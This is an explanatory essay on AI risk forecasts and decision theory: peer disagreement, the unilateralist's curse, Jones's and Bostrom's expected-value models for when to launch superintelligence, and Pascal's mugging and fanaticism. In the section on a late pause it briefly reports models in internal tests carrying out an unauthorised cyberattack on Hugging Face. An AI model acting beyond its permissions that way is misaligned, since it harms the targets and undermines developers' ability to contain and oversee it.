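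AI forecasting may help settle part of the larger dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* expects an answer within a year or two. If AI systems level off near the best human forecasters, that will support the view that human ability is close to the limit for some tasks, which will be harder to defend if they do far better.

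### One change of mind and one slower forecast

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, had long argued that models learn too poorly on the job to replace most workers. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps months. He now expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

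AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions. He argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a change improves a model, which they can test. In mathematics, he thinks the theories people develop while working on problems matter more than the individual answers.

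The weak point in Patel's forecast is its assumption that general learning ability will carry over to other kinds of tasks. His critic Cindy Wu argues that most of the work is turning a vague aim into something a computer can measure without the model learning to cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Those measures would make it easier to automate research on general learning, but they wouldn't necessarily show whether a model gives a patient good advice or runs a company well.

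A reader who has already updated on the mathematical results should not update again just because they convinced Patel. His change of mind is new evidence only to the extent that he knows something the reader doesn't, or has thought about the results more carefully.

Two weeks later Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion (a rapid loop of AI improving AI) within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

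Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens if AI systems do all the research but the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects better AI to keep finding more efficient methods, which would produce still better AI. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that this would continue for long.

Their forecasts are not very far apart when measured in odds. Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely under Kokotajlo's view as under his own. Both also think even a 20% chance is high enough for governments to need a plan.

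The outcomes of their forecasts for 2027 will provide some of that evidence. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated that year. Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any game sold on the online shop Steam. If AI research is not fully automated by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo should lose some confidence, though he already considered that outcome almost as likely as not.

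### Disagreeing with an equal

Two people with good track records can know the same facts and still disagree. Philosophers call them epistemic peers, and disagree about how far each should move towards the other's view.

David Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, because neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, objects that this argument ignores how well each friend reasoned. If one friend calculated correctly, the evidence supports that friend's answer, and the disagreement doesn't cancel that support.

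Christensen's variation helps to show why superintelligence is harder. If one friend announces a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can ignore it, because both accept that a share can't exceed the total. Many sceptics dismiss a 95% chance of doom in the same way, and many worried people dismiss 0.01%, but no test that both sides accept rules out either estimate.

Deciding who counts as a peer is also hard. Adam Elga, who defends giving a peer's view as much weight as one's own, says people should judge each other's reliability apart from the question in dispute. But in messy disputes, people also disagree about so many connected questions that they may have little left to judge by. A sceptic who thinks someone is wrong about intelligence, evolution and the history of technology will not consider that person equally likely to be right about AI. Forecasting records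 help because people can use them to judge reliability without first settling who is right about doom.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot agree to disagree if they meet certain conditions. They need to have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before seeing any evidence, and to update by Bayes' rule. Their current estimates also need to be common knowledge, which means each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Under these conditions, their estimates must be equal.

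Suppose Nadia and Omar both start with even odds that a new model is dangerous, and each runs one private, independent test. Nadia's result is three times as likely if the model is dangerous, so she says 75%. Omar's is twice as likely if it is safe, so he says 33%. Because each knows where the other started, they can work out the strength of each other's evidence and combine it:

1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5, or odds of 3 to 2, which is a credence of 60%

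The two people reach agreement without showing each other their test results. They don't just average their estimates, which would give 54%. If both tests had favored danger by 3 to 1, each person would have said 75% at first and 90% after talking.

The theorem's conditions rarely hold in practice. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that people seldom share a prior and that it is difficult to make honest estimates common knowledge. Both problems are severe for superintelligence. Someone who starts from the fate of large mammals might put the chance of disaster at 50%, and someone who starts from the record of technology might put it at 1%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a disaster as if it won't would move them to 91% and 9%. Both would have updated correctly, and neither could learn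 from the other's number which starting point was right. Honest estimates are also hard to establish because executives, campaigners and professors know that their employers and supporters are listening when they state a figure.

It makes sense to move a long way towards people who disagree with you if they have seen evidence you lack, have done well on similar questions and reached their view independently. Independence is easy to overestimate. The tournament gave its participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. If many participants then settled near 5%, their agreement would add little to the evidence already in the list.

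Disagreement should also make people more careful when any one of them can act alone. Suppose that releasing an AI system would do harm, and that each of four companies able to release it has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they decide independently, there is about a 50% chance that at least one releases it, even though all four mean well. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. A company that is more optimistic than its equally informed rivals should demand stronger evidence before releasing the system than it would if it were the only one deciding. The same applies to a government that can block a treaty by itself and is the only one that wants to.

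## Weighing catastrophe against benefit by expected value

A company deciding whether to release a system, or a government deciding whether to block one, needs more than a probability of disaster. It also has to judge how bad the disaster would be and how much good it would give up by waiting. The standard way to combine these judgements is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

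expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Suppose a patient with heart disease expects to live five more years without an operation. The operation has a 10% chance of killing her at once and a 90% chance of giving her 20 years:

operation: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 years

no operation: 5 years

To do this, she needs a list of outcomes, a probability for each, and a common scale, here years of life. If the operation might also leave her blind, she has to decide how many years with sight are worth 20 years without it. She also has to decide whose welfare counts. If she has young children, she may care less about her average lifespan than about the 10% chance of dying next week.

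The expected value of superintelligence depends greatly on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, only benefits and harms to people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. An impersonal view also includes the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have both analyzed the trade-off between catastrophe and benefit in detail, starting with people alive today.

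### What safety is worth to people alive now

American government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. This isn't the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, applies the same value to a 1% risk that AI kills everyone:

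1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than annual American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or 5–6% of GDP per person. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

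The $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, but money might remove only part of it. In Jones's full model, people choose what share of their income to spend on safety for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The best share, s, satisfies this equation:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. He measures the value of life in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year:

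0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

For his main results, he assumes more optimistically that spending can remove up to half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%.

The right amount to spend on safety can also be zero. Under Jones's main assumptions, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of protection. It would buy only 60 cents' worth if spending were a fifth as effective, or 30 cents' worth if the risk were 0.1%, and in either case people should spend nothing. Someone who agrees with LeCun's reported estimate of below 0.01% can therefore accept all of Jones's economics and still oppose any spending.

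Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable.

| Assumptions | Average best spending | Runs in which at least 1% of GDP is best | Runs in which zero is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0 and 2%, only existing people count | 8.1% of GDP | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Same risk, with modest concern for future people | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
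| Risk between 0 and 10%, only existing people count | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. Jones concludes that societies are very likely spending too little on AI safety, even from a selfish point of view. The 65% is the share of random draws from ranges he picked himself, not the probability that he is right. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. His argument is most persuasive against people who accept a risk of around 1% but think that only concern for distant generations could justify spending much to reduce it.

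### Why wealth justifies little risk and longer life justifies more

That calculation assumes that someone will build advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), Jones asks whether people should use it at all. If AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year people run it, the best time to stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value.

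If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times as rich. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. In both cases, Jones left out the growth people would enjoy without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added ordinary growth of 2% a year, which in one case cut the best running time from 37 years to 15.

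Jones's second model does include ordinary growth, and it treats the choice as one between using AI forever and never using it. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so Jones gives a year at today's income a value of 6. If each doubling of income adds half as much value as the last, even infinite wealth can't raise that value above 7.

Later years count for less in the model, by 1% a year because Jones discounts the future and by another 1% because people die. A value of 7 every year for ever, shrinking by 2% a year, adds up to 7 / 0.02, or 350. Without AI, people start at 6 and approach 7 as the economy grows. Their shortfall of 1 shrinks by a further 2% a year, so it adds up to 1 / 0.04, or 25, which leaves them with 325. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich tomorrow would therefore be worth this much risk of extinction:

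1 − 325/350 = 7.1%

Now suppose the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. Later years then shrink in value by only 1.5% a year, and life with AI is worth 7 / 0.015, or 467:

1 − 325/467 = 30%

Extra wealth can add at most 1 to the value of each year, but an extra year of life adds 7. Jones writes that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". The table gives his highest acceptable risks under three assumptions about income.

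| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling adds about the same) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Fast (each doubling adds half as much) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (each doubling adds a quarter as much) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Two people who agree about what AI will do can still disagree about whether to use it, because they disagree about how much better a billionaire's life is than a dentist's. Economists mostly assume that the benefit of extra money falls quickly as people get richer. On that assumption, economic growth can't justify a 10% risk of extinction, but medical advances can if AI really would extend lives enough.

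### Bostrom's break-even risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also focuses on longer life. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, as some writers have described it, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Call the average remaining life without it L₀ and the average remaining life after a successful launch L₁. If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching gives people more years on average when:

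(1 − risk) × L₁ > L₀

Dividing both sides by L₁ and rearranging gives the break-even risk:

risk < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He sets L₁ at about 1,400 years by assuming that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, a healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, and someone who faced that chance every year would live for another 1 / 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

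1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

At a risk just below 97%, everyone would almost certainly die at once. Average life expectancy still rises, but only because of the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years of life. Bostrom presents the figure as a fact about life expectancy under these assumptions, and he later relaxes several of them. Putting his other assumptions into the same formula shows which ones matter most.

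| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97% |
| Each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before | 93% |
| Each year counts for 3% less than the year before it | 44% |
| The same 3% discount, but life after a successful launch is twice as good | 72% |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years, with no discount | 33% |

The second row uses a rate of decline that Bostrom takes from research on how people value health, which makes a life 35 times as long worth about 14 times as much. The discount makes a much bigger difference. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth 18 and 1,400 are worth only 33, because years after the first century count for almost nothing. Jones's 30% is far below Bostrom's 97% mainly because Jones discounts the future and assumes that lifespans double, while Bostrom starts without a discount and assumes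 that they grow 35-fold.

### How long to wait

Few people propose either launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make it safer. During a year of waiting, about 2.5% of the people now alive die of other causes. If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk every year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting one more year would then cut the risk by nearly two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would have survived the launch.

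The formula for the best waiting time, in years, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.105 for a reduction of 10% a year). The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the result is negative, people should launch at once.

If launching superintelligence today carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, the best wait would be longer if safety work progressed moderately fast than if it progressed slowly or very fast. If the work removes 1% of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch immediately. At 10% a year, the best wait is more than nine years. At 90% a year, it is less than two, because the work is nearly done by then.

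Bostrom then adds the other considerations one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| What the model includes | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good afterwards | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
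| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the centuries that a successful launch would bring count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. A better life after launch shortens the wait because people lose more by delaying. With every factor included and a 50% risk today, people would launch once the risk had fallen to about 21%.

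The best date also differs from person to person. In the first version of the model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live eight more years should want to launch now, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as some ethical theories require, the best date moves earlier.

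### A short pause at the end

All these waits assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety progress will be fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. Once the system exists, researchers no longer have to guess what it will be like. They can probe it directly, run it under restrictions and use its abilities in their own work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then very little progress.

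If that is right, people should pause during the period when pausing achieves the most. In his examples, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some of them, it even helps to speed up beforehand to reach that period sooner. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best launch date then depends on the results, so developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it fails. The tests help only if developers are willing to act on them.

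The case for the late pause assumes that developers can keep a finished system safely in the laboratory, because in the model AI can cause the catastrophe only at launch. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a system able to overpower humanity is dangerous before its release, and the unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face came from models in internal tests. If the danger begins when the system exists, people need to do more of the safety work before they build it, and speeding up early is a mistake. A late pause also requires the leading developer to have a long enough lead to stop, and Bostrom himself puts the current lead at a few months.

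Bostrom also leaves out future generations, the moral status of digital minds and much else. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since nobody controls the date and a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or less cooperative countries. If medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for it. He works through that possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is, although it affects the answer for everyone under about 50.

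### Objections and replies

Olle Häggström admires much of Bostrom's earlier work but was shocked by *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom helped to found the school of thought that gives priority to people in the far future, and has now left them out. In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter called indifference to everyone who does not yet exist "deeply sociopathic". The commenter added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago.

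Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He considers it one part of a more plausible overall view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but Häggström and another commenter suspect that readers will forget the assumptions and remember only that going faster is good. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

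Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. On the forum, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by separating the question of who decides from the question of what the risks are. A patient makes the final decision about surgery, but working out the risks still helps her, and the same kind of calculation can inform whoever decides about AI. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't justify a launch, because an expected-value figure can't show that people have agreed. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation adds years to her life.

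Another objection is that people want things other than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy, the world to continue after they die, and to understand the world they live in. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He thought AI could explain the world to people, and noted that most technology is already a mystery to most of its users. He accepted that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a different analysis, which he had set aside. Leaving it out is a large omission, because many people alive today have that wish, and thwarting it would be a loss to them as well as to their descendants.

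Finally, Häggström doubts that ordinary people value enormous lifespans as the model assumes. He guesses that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom rejects the view that life adds little value after about 70. He argues that people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it is little evidence of how much a 30-year-old would risk for the chance of living past the age of 1,200.

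Bostrom's break-even risk stays high even if the longer lives are unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with 40. The average after a successful launch is still 176 years, and the break-even risk is 77%. A large enough benefit can dominate the sum even when it is unlikely, which is a general difficulty with expected value when the probabilities become very small. The model also gives the worst outcome a value of zero. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could leave people alive under a permanent tyranny that could be worse than death should accept less risk than the formula allows.

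### Counting people who do not exist yet

Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. The two are the same for someone who thinks only of their own survival. On an impersonal view, the risk of extinction is far worse, for the reason Parfit's thought experiment illustrates.

Suppose people can launch superintelligence now with a 10% risk of extinction, or in 20 years with a 5% risk. With Bostrom's figures, about 61% of the people now alive would still be alive in 20 years. Each person alive today can expect:

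launch now: 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years

launch in 20 years: 16 + 0.61 × 0.95 × 1,400 ≈ 822 years

People would live an average of 16 years during the wait. Launching now is better for them by 438 years each.

Now count people born later, and suppose that each of them would also live 1,400 years if humanity survives. They lose nothing by the delay, and they gain five percentage points of survival:

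0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years each

Just seven such people for every person alive today would outweigh the 438 years. If humanity lasts for even a few thousand more years, there could be far more than seven. Bostrom likewise argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

Counting future people does not always favour caution, though. When Jones gave more weight to the future in his second model, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brought only infinite wealth, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI also doubled lifespans. The choice in that model is between using AI and never using it, so refusing it would deprive every later generation of the longer life, whereas a delay would deprive only the people who died during it.

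The impersonal case for waiting therefore depends on the wait ending. Bostrom lists the danger that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban. In the example above, suppose that a permanent ban would leave future people with lives of 73 years and no risk from AI. Waiting 20 years would then be worse for them than launching now if the pause had more than about a 6% chance of becoming permanent.

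## Handling tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

Seven future people for every person now alive were enough to reverse the case for an early launch, and there could be vastly more than seven. If a billion people at a time lived for a century each over the next billion years, ten thousand trillion people would live. Suppose a campaigner says that a donation has a one in ten billion chance of saving them all:

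1/10,000,000,000 × 10,000,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives

This donation has the same expected value as saving a million people for certain, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) shows that a finite outcome can raise the same problem. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are shorthand for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s, each raised to the power of the next, about 7.6 trillion levels high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than either.

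Doubting the mugger doesn't solve the problem. Under one formal version of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Adding an arrow to the number of deaths the mugger threatens takes only a few digits, so it lowers the probability slightly while increasing the deaths enormously. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate this way would let such threats dominate its decisions. He would not pay the mugger himself, but admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

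In Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger offers a reward instead. Pascal's wallet holds money worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

When the mugger offers Pascal 2,000 times the contents of his wallet, Pascal sensibly replies that a bigger promise is less believable. The mugger gets round this by asking, before making another offer, for the probability that he would keep any promise, however generous, and Pascal ends up handing over the wallet.

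Robin Hanson suggested a way to make the reply systematic, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the probability that a given person is in that position should fall roughly in proportion to N. This penalty cancels the size of the mugger's promise. Yudkowsky objected that with numbers this large, no evidence could overcome the penalty, even if the mugger tore open the sky. The penalty would also count against believing that people today can affect trillions of descendants, although anyone who lives early in a long history can do so.

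Some readers of Yudkowsky's post thought the possibilities cancel out, because paying is as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If that is even slightly true of muggers, it is a reason to pay, because the number of threatened deaths is enormous.

### Astronomical waste

A promised utopia exploits the same arithmetic as a threatened extinction. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses the potential for about 100 trillion human lives. He called this loss astronomical waste. Suppose an accelerationist says that a donation has a one in a hundred million chance of bringing that settlement forward by one second:

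1/100,000,000 × 100,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives

That equals the campaigner's million, and the evidence for it is just as thin.

Bostrom accepted very long delays for the sake of safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he reasoned that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. EA Forum's *astronomical waste* notes that writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss if humanity never spreads through space, whereas Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay.

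### The devil's offer

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any guaranteed good, however tiny the chance. The term doesn't refer to how strongly someone holds an opinion. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of a fanatic who would give up a guaranteed utopia for a minute chance of a sufficiently better one.

Most people want to reject this view, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that rejecting it has consequences that are hard to accept. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then keeps offering the same kind of trade.

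| Trades accepted | Happy years | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only a thousandth. Each one looks excellent, but a person who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. There are three possible responses:

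- **Recklessness:** The last ticket really is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas use this word for almost the same view as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** At some point the person should refuse, because no increase in the reward, however large, could make up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it.
- **Giving up transitivity:** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Transitivity means that if tea is better than coffee and coffee is better than water, tea must also be better than water.

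Someone who isn't timid will always find it worth accepting a slightly lower probability of winning for a large enough increase in the payoff. A long enough series of these trades can take them from a certain payoff to a gamble with any probability above zero, however small. If their preferences are transitive, they must prefer that gamble to the certain payoff, which makes them reckless.

Someone who gives up transitivity can lose money. If they prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, they would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with A again. Recklessness also has strange results. A reckless person who would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a long enough life must also give it up for the same chance of living for ever. They would therefore prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, as in Pascal's wager.

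### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. He imagines a donor whose $2,000 could either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the distant future. Wilkinson's intuition favours the malaria charity, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, mock jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000.

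His most original argument concerns ancient India. Suppose Ines rejects fanaticism, so she won't give up the certain rescue of one person for a one in a billion chance of rescuing any number. She also believes that the value of the world is the sum of everything good and bad that ever happens. That sum includes life in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, which she can't change and knows little about. If B is the unknown value of those past events and V is an enormous number of lives, her options are:

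safe: B + 1

risky: B + V with a chance of one in a billion, and otherwise B

If B is uncertain enough, adding one life barely changes Ines's chance of reaching any particular total. The long shot can raise that chance more, whatever the total. An option with a better chance of reaching every total seems clearly better, so Ines should take the long shot. But she knows that if archaeologists discovered the exact value of B, she would return to the safe option, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational to make a choice that you know you would reject after learning more.

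The argument works only if B has a very wide spread, with extreme values fairly likely. For a one in a billion chance, the spread has to be on the scale of a billion lives, which is a lot of uncertainty to have about one Bronze Age civilisation. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that our uncertainty about life on other planets is wide enough. The argument is effective against people who add up value without limit but want to ignore long shots, and less so against anyone who doubts that value adds up in this way.

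### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, because people who keep taking bets they are very unlikely to win will probably end up poor and close to death. Petra Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignored. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

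Under Monton's threshold, Pascal would keep his wallet, because a probability of one in 10 quadrillion falls below it. But the threshold would not rule out the campaigner's one in 10 billion, which is far above it. A threshold high enough to do so would also make people ignore more of the ordinary risks they insure against.

A risk can also fall below a threshold if someone divides it into small enough pieces. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. A century has about 877,000 hours, so the average chance of extinction in any given hour is about 1 in 9 million. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore the chance in each hour, and so ignore the whole 10%. Monton's threshold is low enough that he would still count the risk if it were divided into seconds, but he would ignore it if it were divided into microseconds.

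Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, illustrates a similar problem with a game whose outcome is a random whole number of dollars, from a $1 loss up to a maximum prize. If the maximum is $20,000, each outcome has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, so Buffon's rule would ignore all of them, even though the average payout is about $10,000.

A more careful version, called tail discounting, ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end. Kosonen points out that this rule would probably not ignore extinction, because there are both better and worse outcomes that are likely enough to count. But she also says that people who follow it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. The rule also makes tiny differences in probability decisive near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas show that it could rank a chance of saving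 one life above a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives if the first chance is just above the threshold and the second just below. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads either to equally fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

### Putting a ceiling on value

Bounded utility means that there is a limit to how much any outcome can count. Jones's assumption that even infinite wealth can't raise the value of a year above 7 is a limit of this kind. For lives, we could use a formula like this:

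value of saving n lives = 10 billion × n / (n + 10 billion)

Saving a few lives counts almost in full, but no rescue can count for more than 10 billion lives. The campaigner's ten thousand trillion lives therefore count as almost 10 billion, and a one in ten billion chance of saving them counts as about one life instead of a million.

The drawback is that equally good lives no longer count equally. With this formula, saving 8 billion people has a value of 4.4 billion, and saving another 8 billion on a second planet adds only 1.7 billion. If the limit applies to everything good that ever happens, rescuing people on Earth also matters less when life has gone well in distant galaxies, even though those galaxies have nothing to do with the rescue.

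Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a fair coin to show how extreme this can become:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second gamble | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the first gamble is better, and one second of misery outweighs an even chance of a vastly longer life. Beckstead and Thomas think a limit is more plausible for years added to one person's life than for other goods, such as the number of people who have good lives. Someone could therefore accept a limit on the value of a longer life without accepting one on the value of future generations.

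### Giving weak estimates less weight

Taking the campaigner's one in ten billion at face value may be a mistake. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to determine how small a very small probability is. Nobody could distinguish one in ten billion from one in ten trillion, yet the second figure would reduce the expected value from a million lives to a thousand.

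In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed combining such estimates with a prior, here meaning what similar actions usually achieve. If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the formula is:

adjusted estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = (spread of the prior)² / [(spread of the prior)² + (error in the estimate)²]

Suppose donations of a certain size usually save one life, with a spread of two. A well-studied charity estimates that it will save ten lives, with a typical error of two, so w is ½ and the adjusted estimate is 5.5 lives. The campaigner estimates a million lives, but that could easily be wrong by a million, so w is about 4 in a trillion and the adjusted estimate is 1.000004 lives. The charity's adjusted estimate is higher because it has much better evidence for its claim.

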